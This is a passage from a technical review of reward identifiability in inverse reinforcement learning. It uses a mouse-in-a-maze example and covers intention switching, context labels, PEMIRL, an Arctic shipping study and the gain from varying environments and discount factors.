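An analyst who assumes that the mouse expects its intention to last divides 1.44 by γ and concludes that the port is worth only 1.6 more than the nest. The error grows as switching becomes more frequent:

| Probability of keeping the intention | Probability of heading for the port when thirsty | Inferred advantage of the port (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.86 | 2.0 |
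| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −1.6 |

In the last row, the thirsty mouse usually heads for the nest because it will probably want to be home by the time it arrives. The analyst infers that it dislikes the port. At 0.5, the mouse follows the same policy under both intentions, so the earlier step of separating the intentions would have failed.

The wrong assumption can also make one intention's reward appear in another's map. If the home intention is replaced with an exploring intention that has no preference between the two places, and each intention persists with probability 0.9, the port's true advantage is 2 for thirsty mice and 0 for exploring mice, but the analyst infers 1.8 and 0.2. Exploring mice seem to prefer the port slightly because they expect to be thirsty later. In this small example, an analyst who knows that the mouse anticipates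 changes of intention can correct the error by multiplying the inferred advantages by the inverse of Λ, provided Λ has full rank.

In a larger environment, suppose the analyst uses the correct V for the present intention but leaves out the switching. The error in the reward for action a in state s is then

γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_z′ Λ(z′ | z) [V(s′, z′) − V(s′, z)]

A small chance of switching can matter because V accumulates reward over many steps. If γ = 0.99, the chance of switching is 5 percent, and the next state is worth 10 more under the other intention, the error is about 0.5.

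If the rewards are unrestricted, an analyst can't use held-out log-likelihood to determine whether an agent anticipates changes in its intention or expects its current intention to last. For any set of component policies, some rewards reproduce the policies exactly under the first assumption, and different rewards do so under the second.

HIQL and SWIRL both assume that the agent does not anticipate switches between intentions. In HIQL, the future term for each intention contains only that intention's own values. In SWIRL, Ke and colleagues likewise compute the values for each reward separately, even though the switching probabilities depend on location. In their gridworld simulation, a visit to the water port makes the home intention more likely. An agent that anticipated switches would include this effect in the value of going there, but SWIRL leaves it out. The simulation could not reveal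 any resulting error, because Ke and colleagues generated the agent's behaviour under the same assumption they used to fit it.

Models with gradual change make a similar assumption. Ashwood and colleagues compute the policy at time t as though the reward at time t would last, and Wang and colleagues recover changing reward weights by subtracting a future value computed from the present moment's values. This assumption makes each time step a separate calculation, and it may be right for mice, though nobody knows how well a thirsty mouse foresees that it will soon have drunk enough.

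### Blends of maps

Even if the analyst knows the total reward of a smooth blend at every moment, the maps can still be recombined, as in the earlier example of "water" and "home". To see how much freedom this leaves, write the weights as a matrix A, with a row for each time and a column for each map, and the maps as a matrix U, with a row for each map. The rewards are the product AU. For any invertible K × K matrix M,

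(A M⁻¹)(M U) = A U

so remixing the maps by M and the weights by its inverse leaves every reward unchanged. M contains K² free numbers. With two maps, two of the four change the scale of each map and the other two mix the maps together. Ashwood and colleagues list the rescaling among their model's ambiguities, but not the mixing.

Their method chooses one solution by penalising the sum of the squared entries of the maps and the squared changes in the weights from one step to the next. It starts from random maps and weights, then improves each in turn while holding the other fixed. The penalties rule out most remixes. For example, rescaling a map usually changes the total penalty.

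Rotations leave both penalties unchanged. With two maps, a rotation by 45 degrees replaces "water" and "home" with (water + home)/√2 and (water − home)/√2. If the weights were 3 on water and 1 on home, they become 2.83 and 1.41. The squared weights still add up to 10, and the sums of the squared weight changes and the squared map entries also stay the same. The likelihood doesn't change either, so we can't tell from the data or the penalties whether the maps should be "water" and "home" or their scaled sum and difference. With K maps, K(K − 1)/2 such angles are free.

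In their simulated gridworld, Ashwood and colleagues nevertheless recovered maps close to the true ones, after adjusting them for the ambiguities they list. The objective is the same for every rotation, so something else, perhaps the starting values, must have favoured the right one. The true maps are unknown for real mice, so it would be worth rotating the fitted maps to see which features persist. Letting the weights of different maps drift at different speeds could also remove the tie between rotations, because a rotation would then mix fast weights with slow ones. Ashwood and colleagues used one speed for all the maps to have fewer settings to tune.

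Remixing preserves the total reward, so it does not affect their finding that home becomes more rewarding than water after about six seconds. But it can change how we interpret an individual map. For a second group of mice, which had free access to water outside the maze, they report a "home" map and an "explore" map. The explore map gives a reward at many nodes but a strongly negative one at home. Adding some multiple c of the home map to the explore map would remove that negative value, and lowering the home map's weight by c times the explore map's weight would keep the total reward the same at every moment. The choice of mix therefore determines whether exploring mice appear to dislike home or just to care less about it early in a trip.

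An analyst can rule out mixing by assuming that each map has a place where it alone gives a reward. For thirsty mice, this could mean that the water map is zero at home and the home map is zero at the port. This leaves only the scale of each map undetermined. But if thirsty mice avoid home, then under this assumption only the weight on the home map can represent their dislike of it.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

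Restrictions on the reward can also remove the freedom to choose V. The most common one is that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. The rewards of any two actions a and b in the same state then cancel, which leaves

log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = γ Σ_s′ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] V(s′)

In the labyrinth, this gives 381 equations for 127 unknown values, so for most policies they have no solution. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward exists exactly when the equations have a solution, so an analyst can test the restriction. For the mouse with a nest and a port, a state-only reward requires the mouse to be equally likely to head for the port from either place. Under the water intention, the mouse heads for the port with probability 0.8 from the nest but only 0.5 from the port itself, so no state-only reward can produce this policy. Fitting one anyway would misrepresent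 the behaviour. In such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution for V, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small instead of forbidding it.

When a state-only reward exists, it may still not be unique. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, and these links can form chains. If moves are deterministic, Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when these chains connect all the states. The labyrinth meets this condition if the mouse can stay where it is, because each node is then linked to its neighbours. Without the option to stay, every move in a branching maze goes between a node at an even depth and one at an odd depth, so the links never connect the two groups. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward at every even node and subtracting 1 at every odd node would then leave the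 mouse's behaviour unchanged.

Memory can remove the benefit of this restriction. SWIRL's main model for the labyrinth treats the previous and current nodes together as the state. From the pair (x, y), the mouse can reach only pairs that begin with y, so pairs with different first nodes are never linked. The reward r(x, y) therefore keeps one free number for every node, just like an unrestricted reward on single nodes:

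r(x, y) → r(x, y) + Φ(x) − γ Φ(y)

This matters for the simulated water port of Ke and colleagues, where the agent earns a reward both for arriving and for leaving. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 0.9 from the reward for arriving, adding 1 to the reward for leaving and adding 0.1 to the reward for remaining there doesn't change the behaviour. SWIRL recovered the true maps accurately in this simulation, but it can't have done so from the likelihood alone. In a fit to real mice, separating a reward for reaching water from a reward for moving on afterwards requires evidence beyond the behaviour.

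### Known features and reference actions

Another restriction is to build the reward from a short list of known features. Suppose the nest-and-port mouse receives only two fixed bonuses, one for being at the port and one for moving. Its water policy then determines both bonuses, 0.99 for being at the port and 0.69 for moving.

Known features remove the ambiguity only if no combination of them amounts to potential shaping, except one that just adds a constant to the reward. If the list leaves out something the agent cares about, the fit attributes its effect to the listed features. For example, a mouse that left the port because of a frightening smell might appear to enjoy moving.

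Economists often fix the reward of one reference action in every state, an approach that Kang traces to work by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. If action a₀ has a known reward g(s), the reward formula becomes an equation for V:

V(s) = g(s) − log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′)

This equation has a unique solution because γ is less than 1, and V then determines the rewards of all the other actions. Unlike the state-only restriction, this restriction fits any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so the behaviour of a single intention in one environment can never show that it is false.

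Applied to the same water policy, with staying as the reference action at zero reward, it gives a very different map from the one based on features:

| Place and action | V = 0 | Bonuses for the port and for moving | Staying is worth zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| nest, stay | −1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| nest, move | −0.22 | 0.69 | 9.63 |
| port, stay | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0 |
| port, move | −0.69 | 1.69 | −8.25 |

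All three rewards produce exactly the same behaviour, yet leaving the port is the best entry in one map and by far the worst in another. If staying at the port is really worth 0.5, the inferred reward for going there should be 5.13 instead of 9.63, and the reward for leaving should be −3.25 instead of −8.25. An error of 0.5 in the assumed reward therefore causes errors of 4.5 and 5 in the inferred rewards. These are so large because a mouse could stay at the port indefinitely, so a mistake in the reward for one step changes V by up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10 times as much. A one-off action whose reward the experimenter controls would be a better reference than staying at the port.

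### When the agent faces a deadline

Behaviour under a known deadline can determine the reward with no assumption about its form, except that it doesn't change over time. On the last step only immediate rewards matter, so the agent's action probabilities show how the actions' immediate rewards compare in each state. One step earlier, the probabilities also depend on the value of where each action leads. Suppose the mouse at the nest moves to the port with probability 0.5 when it has one step left and 0.7 when it has two. The log-odds rise from 0 to 0.85, and dividing by γ = 0.9 shows that being at the port with one step left is worth 0.94 more than being at the nest, a comparison that behaviour without a deadline never provides.

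Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under the following conditions the behaviour determines the reward for every state and action, up to a constant:

- Each action has a certain outcome, and the agent always starts in the same state.
- The agent plans for a fixed number of steps, and its reward function stays the same throughout.
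- For some number of steps T₀, the agent can arrive at any combination of state and action in exactly T₀ steps, and the planning horizon is at least 2T₀.

If the agent can reach every state-action pair from every other, a suitable horizon exists exactly when the lengths of all loops have no common divisor greater than one. A single state where the agent can stay put is enough, because it creates a loop of length one. A branching maze where the agent can never stay put has no suitable horizon, because every loop has an even length.

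The proof has two stages. First, when actions have deterministic outcomes, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total discounted reward, so the observer can compare these totals across trajectories. Second, the observer works out the reward of each step from these comparisons, which requires the agent's possible trajectories to be varied enough.

This argument can fail when outcomes are random. Kim and colleagues give the example of an environment that sends the agent to a uniformly random state whatever it does. Even if the reward is 10 higher in one state than in the others under every action, the agent has no reason to prefer any action, so it behaves as it would under a constant reward.

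Cao and colleagues extend the result to random outcomes and to any known reward at the deadline. If the agent can be in any state just before the deadline, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when different action sequences produce enough linearly independent patterns of expected state visits. This condition holds for a horizon of only seven steps if we treat the labyrinth as a tree whose nodes all lie within six moves of the entrance and the mouse can wait at the entrance.

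Kim and colleagues recommend that neuroscientists design mazes in which the mouse can remain still, which they say guarantees identifiability. That guarantee depends on a deadline, which the mice in the labyrinth didn't face. HIQL and SWIRL also describe each intention by a policy that doesn't depend on the time remaining, and such a policy leaves V undetermined however often the mouse can stand still.

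Imposing a deadline would also make it harder to separate the intentions. The mouse in the example moves with probability 0.7 and then 0.5 under one unchanging reward, but a model that doesn't track time could fit the change as a switch between two intentions. The analyst would have to estimate each component policy separately for every number of steps remaining, and the mouse would have to keep one intention until the deadline, or at least expect to. If there is no deadline, changing the environment or the discount factor can provide the missing comparison between states.

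## When context labels help

Many datasets record more than states and actions. A driver may note the purpose of each trip, and an experimenter knows which mice went without water before a session. Context labels like these can help to separate the intentions. How much they help depends on how the label relates to the hidden intention:

| What the label does | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
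| names the intention exactly | a driver always records the true purpose of a trip | every component policy and share |
| names the intention with errors | the driver sometimes records the wrong purpose | the same, if the analyst knows the error rates; otherwise bounds |
| only shifts how often each intention occurs | thirstier mice seek water more often, but in the same way | bounds, which further evidence can narrow to one answer |
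| also changes the options or the rewards | an experimenter closes a corridor or sweetens the water | nothing certain about the components without other assumptions |

### Labels that name the intention

With exact labels, the analyst can estimate each component policy from its own group of demonstrations. But the reward ambiguity remains, so three intentions in the labyrinth still leave 381 values of V unknown.

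A task name may record what someone asked for, which is not always what the agent pursued, so labels are worth checking. Suppose mice at a junction can turn left, turn back or turn right, with probabilities (0.625, 0.1, 0.275) in demonstrations labelled "water" and (0.275, 0.1, 0.625) in those labelled "home". If the labels are exact and each demonstration contains two independent choices, mice should turn left twice in 39 percent of "water" demonstrations, since 0.625² = 0.391. If a quarter of the "water" demonstrations really follow the home intention, and mice turn left with probability 0.8 under the water intention and 0.1 under the home intention, they should turn left twice in 48 percent.

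An analyst who knows how often the labels are wrong can correct for the errors. If each label is right for 75 percent of the demonstrations that carry it, the true water policy is 1.5 times the action probabilities under the "water" label minus 0.5 times those under the "home" label, or (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The result is sensitive to the assumed accuracy, with a left-probability of 0.74 at 80 percent and 0.89 at 70 percent. Below about 69 percent the formula produces negative probabilities, so the accuracy cannot be that low if it is the same for both labels.

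### Labels that only shift the mix

If the error rates are unknown, the analyst can still use the fact that the shares of the intentions vary with the label but their policies do not. Henry, Kitamura and Salanié (2014), in *Partial identification of finite mixtures in econometric models*, call this an exclusion restriction. It applies to error-prone labels if the errors are unrelated to behaviour given the intention. It also applies to variables that don't identify an intention, such as a person's region, when one type of person is more common in some regions than in others.

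Suppose the two sets of probabilities above come from mice that went without water and mice that did not, with two intentions and one choice per demonstration. An observer who didn't know which mice had gone without water could learn almost nothing about the component policies. Labeling each demonstration with this information gives the observer two different weighted averages of the same two component policies. All four policies therefore lie on one straight line, with the components at or beyond the observed points.

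Every point on that line gives turning back a probability of 0.1, so both intentions must do so too. One component lies between the first observed policy and (0.9, 0.1, 0), where the line reaches the limit of possible probabilities. The other lies between the second observed policy and (0, 0.1, 0.9). Any pair within these ranges fits perfectly, including these three:

| Component that favours left | Component that favours right | Share favouring left, deprived mice | Share favouring left, other mice |
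|---|---|---|---|
| (0.625, 0.1, 0.275) | (0.275, 0.1, 0.625) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.31 |

A softmax policy can get arbitrarily close to the last row but cannot reach it, because it gives every action a nonzero probability. The data also show that going without water raises the share of the intention that favours left by at least 39 percentage points.

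Henry and colleagues prove that K intentions leave K(K − 1) free numbers, however many actions there are. Two intentions therefore leave two free numbers, and three leave six. These numbers are bounded because every probability must stay between zero and one. The result requires at least K possible outcomes and at least K contexts with sufficiently different mixes.

The exclusion restriction is partly testable. If a third group of mice chose with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), its policy would lie off the line, and two intentions with fixed policies could not explain all three groups. Henry and colleagues use this idea to find the smallest number of components that fits. They start with two and add one at a time until a solution exists. If the test fails, the analyst cannot tell from it whether there is a third intention or whether the label changes the policies.

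More assumptions can narrow the range to a single answer, but different assumptions lead to different ends of it. If each intention has a context in which it is the only one, the policies observed in those contexts are the components. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) uses a condition of this kind to infer hidden actions from recordings without action labels, with the demonstrator's identity as the context. The method chooses the least spread-out components that fit the data. For the mice, it would return the first row of the table, which is wrong if the second row is true.

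With three or more components, Schur's condition does not require pure contexts, but the mixes must vary widely between contexts. For three intentions with linearly independent policies, six contexts would be enough if each left out one intention and mixed the other two in a 3:1 ratio, and together they covered every such combination. The proof treats each state separately, so the analyst must still match the components across states. Schur matches them by assuming that transitions vary continuously across a connected space, which does not apply to a maze of separate nodes.

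The opposite assumption, that each intention has an action the other never takes, selects the last row. Jochmans, Henry and Salanie, in *Inference On Two-Component Mixtures Under Tail Restrictions*, obtain a unique answer for two components from an exclusion restriction and restrictions on the tails of the distributions. This approach does not suit a maze, because a finite set of actions has no tails and softmax policies give every action positive probability.

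A second choice in each demonstration is more useful than either assumption. As before, the two left-probabilities p satisfy p² = up + v for some constants u and v. If the second row of the table is true, deprived mice turn left twice in 48.25 percent of demonstrations and other mice do so in 16.75 percent, which gives

0.4825 = 0.625u + v

0.1675 = 0.275u + v

The solution is u = 0.9 and v = −0.08, so the roots of p² = 0.9p − 0.08 are 0.8 and 0.1. Without a label, an observer needs three choices per demonstration to separate two intentions with unknown shares. The label replaces one of those choices because it acts as a third view in Kruskal's theorem.

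In a switching model, the agent's own past can be the label. Henry and colleagues point out that if behaviour depends only on the present intention and the last m observations, the observation just before those automatically satisfies the exclusion restriction, since it bears on which intention is active now but has no other influence on the present choice. This is how persistence helps to separate intentions. Unmodelled memory is damaging because, if the mouse remembers further back than the analyst assumes, the earlier observation affects the choice directly and the restriction fails.

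### When the label changes behaviour too

The bounds can be badly wrong if the label changes the component policies. Suppose both intentions have a share of one half in both groups of mice, but going without water changes how the mice pursue each goal:

| | Intention that favours left | Intention that favours right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived mice | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) | (0.30, 0.17, 0.53) | (0.625, 0.1, 0.275) |
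| Other mice | (0.53, 0.17, 0.30) | (0.02, 0.03, 0.95) | (0.275, 0.1, 0.625) |

The averages are the same as before, so the analyst would again conclude that the left-favouring intention turns left with a probability between 0.625 and 0.9. The true values are 0.95 and 0.53, both outside that range. The analyst would also wrongly conclude that the label changes the shares. These errors are a realistic risk when the label is thirst, since a thirstier mouse may seek water both more often and more single-mindedly.

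For an anticipating agent, the restriction can fail even if the label does not change any reward. In the earlier example with a nest and a port, a thirsty mouse heads for the port with probability 0.81 if it keeps its intention with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.59 if it keeps its intention with probability 0.6. So if the agent knows the label, a label that makes goals change more often also changes the component policies. Henry and colleagues suggest looking for variables that the agent does not know when it decides. Such a variable would avoid this problem.

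If the label closes a corridor or changes the reward, the analyst can treat it as part of the state and look for a different variable that shifts the mix within each value of the label. Kitamura and Laage (2018) show in *Nonparametric Analysis of Finite Mixtures* that an exclusion restriction is not always needed. In one of their results for two components, the context can change each component's average outcome, and the shares can depend on the context in any way. The outcome must be a number, such as running speed, and the spread around each component's average must keep the same shape across contexts.

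Suppose a longer time without water raises a mouse's average speed by 3 cm/s when it seeks water and by 1 cm/s when it heads home. If water trips dominate among the fastest speeds and home trips among the slowest, the fast end of the distribution moves by 3 cm/s and the slow end by 1 cm/s. If the overall average rises by 2.2 cm/s and the shares of the two kinds of trip have not changed, 60 percent of the trips are for water, because 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. If the shares do change, the relative weight of the two ends shows by how much. The method works only if the two averages respond differently to the context. Whether the two ends belong to different kinds of trip can be checked from the data. But the method cannot separate policies over left, back and right, because these actions, unlike speeds, do not lie on a scale along which their distribution could shift.

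Another option is to recover only what the intentions have in common. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, allow permanent hidden types to be related to the observed variables in any way. Suppose mice differ in how much they like turning left but share the same penalty for changing direction. The sequences left, left, right, right and left, right, left, right have the same start, end and number of left turns. Their relative frequency depends on the penalty and not on the hidden type, so it identifies the penalty. The method does not recover the distribution of types, and it fails if the penalty differs between types.

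### PEMIRL: inferring a context from one demonstration

Some methods infer a hidden context from behaviour when no label exists. A well-known example is PEMIRL, which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, designed for mixed demonstrations of related tasks. It represents the context as a short list of numbers that stays the same throughout a demonstration, so it is a trajectory-level mixture with a continuous range of intentions. Training repeats these steps:

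1. An inference network reads a demonstration and outputs a probability distribution over contexts, from which the method draws one.
2. A policy network receives this context as an extra input and produces new trajectories.
3. A reward network, which also receives the context, learns to score the demonstrated steps above the policy's steps.
4. The inference network learns to recover the context from the new trajectories, and the reward network adjusts to make this easier.
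5. The policy network learns to earn more of the current reward.

The fourth step increases the mutual information between context and trajectory, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Without this step, the reward network could ignore the context. The trained model can infer a reward for a new task from a single demonstration.

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on four simulated tasks, including steering a point around a barrier to a goal. When the environment stayed the same, it did about as well as two methods that copy behaviour. It did better than the alternatives when the researchers moved the barrier to the other side after the demonstration, which made copying the old route fail. An agent trained on PEMIRL's reward scored −9.0 on average, compared with about −29 for the alternatives and −5.4 for an expert. In a separate comparison on this task, removing the mutual-information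 term lowered the score from −14.1 to −39.2.

These experiments show that PEMIRL can exploit hidden goals when they exist. Yu and colleagues generated the demonstrations by giving simulated experts different goals, so the tests could not show whether a hidden context is needed to explain behaviour whose causes are unknown. Good scores also do not show the structure of the context. In the moved-barrier task, the true context had three dimensions, yet a model with one dimension scored −10.6, better than models with three or five. The mutual-information term favours any context that can be inferred from the trajectory, which could be a starting place or a habitual route as well as a goal.

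### Arctic shipping: does hidden context help?

In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) examined this question using 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, recorded over nine shipping seasons. They divided the sea into hexagonal cells about 6.9 km wide and treated each move to a neighbouring cell as an action. The state had 20 features: five for ice and weather, six for position relative to the goal, and nine for the vessel.

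The study compared three models. The first had a linear reward shared by all vessels, and the second had a shared reward computed by a neural network. The third was a version of PEMIRL that used the same network but added a hidden context of eight numbers for each vessel, inferred from three of its voyages. The test covered other voyages by 41 vessels that the models had not seen in training.

| Model | Held-out log-likelihood, averaged over decisions | Averaged over vessels |
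|---|---|---|
| Linear shared reward | −1.76 | −1.85 |
| Nonlinear shared reward | −1.49 | −1.44 |
| Nonlinear reward with hidden context | −1.62 | −1.62 |

On average across vessels, the nonlinear reward raised the likelihood of the held-out actions by 50.9 percent, and adding the hidden context then reduced it by 16.5 percent. Comparing PEMIRL only with the linear model would have shown a gain of about 26 percent, which an analyst could easily have attributed to hidden preferences. A replication in the ice-free Gulf of St. Lawrence, with fewer features and a single training run, found the same pattern, with a gain of 8.5 percent from the nonlinear reward and then a loss of 12.8 percent from the hidden context.

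Changing the hidden context altered the reward 60 percent as much as changing the state and action did. But a linear function of the context predicted much of the variation in the nine vessel features (R² = 0.63), so the context largely repeated information that the reward network already had.

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues therefore removed the nine vessel features from all the models, after preregistering the hypothesis that hidden context might make up for the loss. The results did not support the hypothesis, as the shared nonlinear reward scored −1.38 per vessel and PEMIRL −1.57. However, the shared model did slightly better without the vessel features than with them. The features apparently gave it little information about route choice, so the context had little to replace. Removing a feature that the shared model depends on, such as ice, would be a stronger test.

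Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also propose a check for whether hidden context is needed. The analyst finds which aspects of behaviour vary most between demonstrators, then measures that variation again after accounting for observed conditions. In the Arctic data, vessels differed mainly in speed. Among 330 voyages on routes with at least three voyages each, the variance in speed between vessels was 3.66 times the variance within vessels. Subtracting each route's average speed reduced this ratio to 0.44. They conclude that most of the apparent difference between vessels came from the routes they sailed. A large remaining difference would have been a reason to try a hidden context.

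The check takes little effort and is worth running first, but it can miss hidden intentions. If captains with different priorities choose different routes, subtracting the route averages removes part of what the analyst is looking for. The models also did not include speed as an action, so they could not have used the difference that stood out most.

The vessels may still have had hidden preferences despite the 16.5 percent loss, because this version of PEMIRL also failed to find preferences that Vaidheeswaran and colleagues had built into simulated vessels. Each simulated vessel had one of two hidden habits, which favoured different compass directions. A model given each vessel's habit could have gained 0.133 per decision over a shared policy. PEMIRL scored −1.60, compared with −1.48 for the shared nonlinear reward, and its inferred contexts predicted the habit no better than chance. This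 test used one training run and ten test vessels.

The results also depended on how the researchers measured performance. A new agent trained on the nonlinear reward reached its goal in 59 percent of voyages, with or without hidden context, compared with about 18 percent for the linear reward. But routes computed directly from the linear reward were closest to the real ones, while those from the two nonlinear rewards were 12 to 14 times too long.

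The study gives each vessel one context for all its voyages, so it does not test whether intentions change between voyages or within them. A captain might hurry on one voyage and save fuel on the next, and a vessel-level context would average the two. Models that predicted each move from the earlier part of the same voyage did much better than all the reward models, with a best score of −0.82 per decision. The gain could reflect an intention specific to the voyage, but a ship that tends to hold its course would produce a similar one.

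## What varied environments and discount factors add

Even when an intention's policy is known perfectly, its reward is determined only up to one free number V(s) per state, and labelling the demonstrations does not change that. This freedom comes from potential shaping, and the shaping term depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. A reward change that leaves behaviour the same will therefore usually alter it if the transition probabilities or the discount factor are different.

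The mouse with only a nest and a port shows how much a second setting can add. At γ = 0.9, its water policy moves from the nest to the port with probability 0.8 and leaves the port with probability 0.5. Three very different rewards produced exactly this policy, but they predict different behaviour at γ = 0.5:

| Reward that fits at γ = 0.9 | Moves from nest to port at γ = 0.5 | Leaves port at γ = 0.5 |
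|---|---|---|
| V = 0 everywhere | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| bonuses of 0.99 for the port and 0.69 for moving | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| staying is worth zero | 0.99 | 0.03 |

An experimenter can't directly set a mouse's discount factor γ, but can lower its effective value by removing the mouse from the maze with a fixed probability at each step. This works if the mouse knows the probability and what happens after removal doesn't depend on where the mouse was. For example, a mouse with γ = 0.9 and a 4 in 9 chance of removal at each step behaves as though γ were 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

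### The condition for two settings

Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies of one intention in two settings, with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ and transition probabilities P₁ and P₂. Each policy gives a formula for the reward. If the reward is the same in both settings, the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

log π₁(a | s) − log π₂(a | s) = V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ P₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′) − V₁(s) + γ₁ Σ_s′ P₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′)

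The analyst knows the left side and must solve for V₁ and V₂. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is unique up to a constant if the two settings differ enough for these equations to determine V₁ or V₂ up to a constant. Adding more settings does not remove the constant. The scale of the reward is known only if the agent is equally consistent in both settings, as the equation assumes.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a condition that a computer can check. For each of the two settings, they stack the matrices I − γP_a for all actions a, where P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a. They then put the two stacks side by side. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the combined matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The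 required rank is 3 for the nest-and-port mouse and 253 for the labyrinth. In all 100 random trials with 18 states and five actions, the matrix had the required rank of 35.

Rolland and colleagues show that if only the discount factor changes, the condition for identifying the reward is the same one that makes a state-only reward unique in a single environment. The labyrinth therefore meets this condition if the mouse can stand still. If it can't, a bonus for even-depth nodes is undetectable at any discount factor, because the mouse collects it on every other step whatever it does.

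A second discount factor would also help with SWIRL's main model, where behaviour under one discount factor can't distinguish a reward for reaching water from a reward for moving on. If the mouse can stand still, behaviour under two discount factors determines the reward up to an added constant.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a simulated problem with ten states and five actions. Fitting the policy for γ = 0.95 alone reproduced the behaviour but gave the wrong reward. Adding the policy for γ = 0.25 recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, apart from small numerical errors.

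They started from exact policies. When policies are estimated, the two settings should be far apart. Suppose the analyst of the nest-and-port mouse solves three of the four equations and keeps the fourth as a check. An error of 0.1 in the estimated log-probability of staying at the port when γ = 0.9 then shifts V(port) − V(nest) by 0.125 if the other discount factor is 0.5, and by 1.7 if it is 0.85. Tiny errors in the transition probabilities can also make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have full rank. Rolland and colleagues give a safe threshold that grows in proportion to the estimation error.

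### Settings that add nothing

Two different settings can give the same information about the reward. Suppose the nest-and-port mouse has γ = 0.9 and a door that always opens. In a second setting, γ = 0.95 and the door opens on only 9 of every 19 attempts, in either direction; when it doesn't open, the mouse stays where it is. The higher discount factor doubles the difference in long-run value between the two places, and the sticking door cancels this exactly, since 0.95 × 9/19 × 2 = 0.9. The mouse therefore behaves identically in both settings, whatever its reward. If only the door or only the discount factor had changed, the mouse's behavior in the two settings would have determined the reward.

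Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments we observe. Suppose a lamp in the maze turns on and off by itself, and the state includes whether it is lit. The mouse may enjoy the light, but it can't do anything to get more of it, so we can't learn this from its behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be identified, even up to a constant, if some part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state.

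This ambiguity in the reward matters less if the goal is to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid with 400 states in which wind pushed the agent around. The behaviour of four agents, each in a different wind, was not enough to determine the reward, but any reward that fitted all four gave the right policy in a wind that none of them had faced. The same would hold for the lamp as long as the mouse could not control it.

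Known features can remove the remaining ambiguity. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, where productivity changes independently of those decisions, two settings gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward up to a constant. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the two settings determined all three weights exactly. The restriction also removed the ambiguity about the constant, because no combination of the three features is constant.

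### Unknown discount factors

These results assume that the analyst knows both discount factors. If the water policies had discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 but the analyst believed the second was 0.7, the equations would still have a solution. That solution would put the bonus for moving at −0.08 in the nest and 1.46 at the port, when the true bonus is 0.69 in both places.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study agents that share a state-only reward but have different, unknown discount factors. In one small simulated task with two agents, some reward fitted the agents' behaviour for every pair of discount factors they tried, and about 40 percent of those rewards transferred badly to new tasks. With three agents, only the true discount factors allowed a fit, in this task and in two others. Rawat and Rust summarise the work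 as showing that different planning horizons identify both rewards and discount factors. This overstates the result, which comes from a search over three small tasks, and Yao and colleagues leave open when the reward is identifiable in general. They also leave to future work the case where rewards and planning horizons both vary, which matters for agents with several intentions.

An agent might not discount by a constant factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that earlier identifiability results, including those of Cao and colleagues, assume a constant factor.

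### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how few environments are enough if the experimenter can design them freely. Their agent always takes a best action, and its reward depends only on the state. The experiments have two stages:

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Its choices show which state in each pair is better. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state after about log₂ |S| experiments, and a similar contest finds the worst.
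2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α separately for each state, halving the range of possible values each time, until the agent is nearly indifferent.

For 127 states and an accuracy of 1 percent of the range between the best and worst rewards, this takes about 21 experiments, because each experiment tests many states at once. The reward's additive constant and scale remain unknown. The scale is unknown because an agent that always takes the best action reveals only which action it prefers, while a softmax agent also reveals how strongly it prefers it.

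An experimenter can't build a real maze that sends a mouse from any node to any other, so Amin and Singh also consider the case where only a limited set of environments is available. Their method chooses the next environment that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of the remaining reward functions. It needs only a logarithmic factor more than n experiments to get close to the best result possible with n. They simulated a 10 × 10 grid in which the experimenter could place walls and the best square had a reward of 10. Even the best of their fits from a single environment was off by more than 5 at some square.

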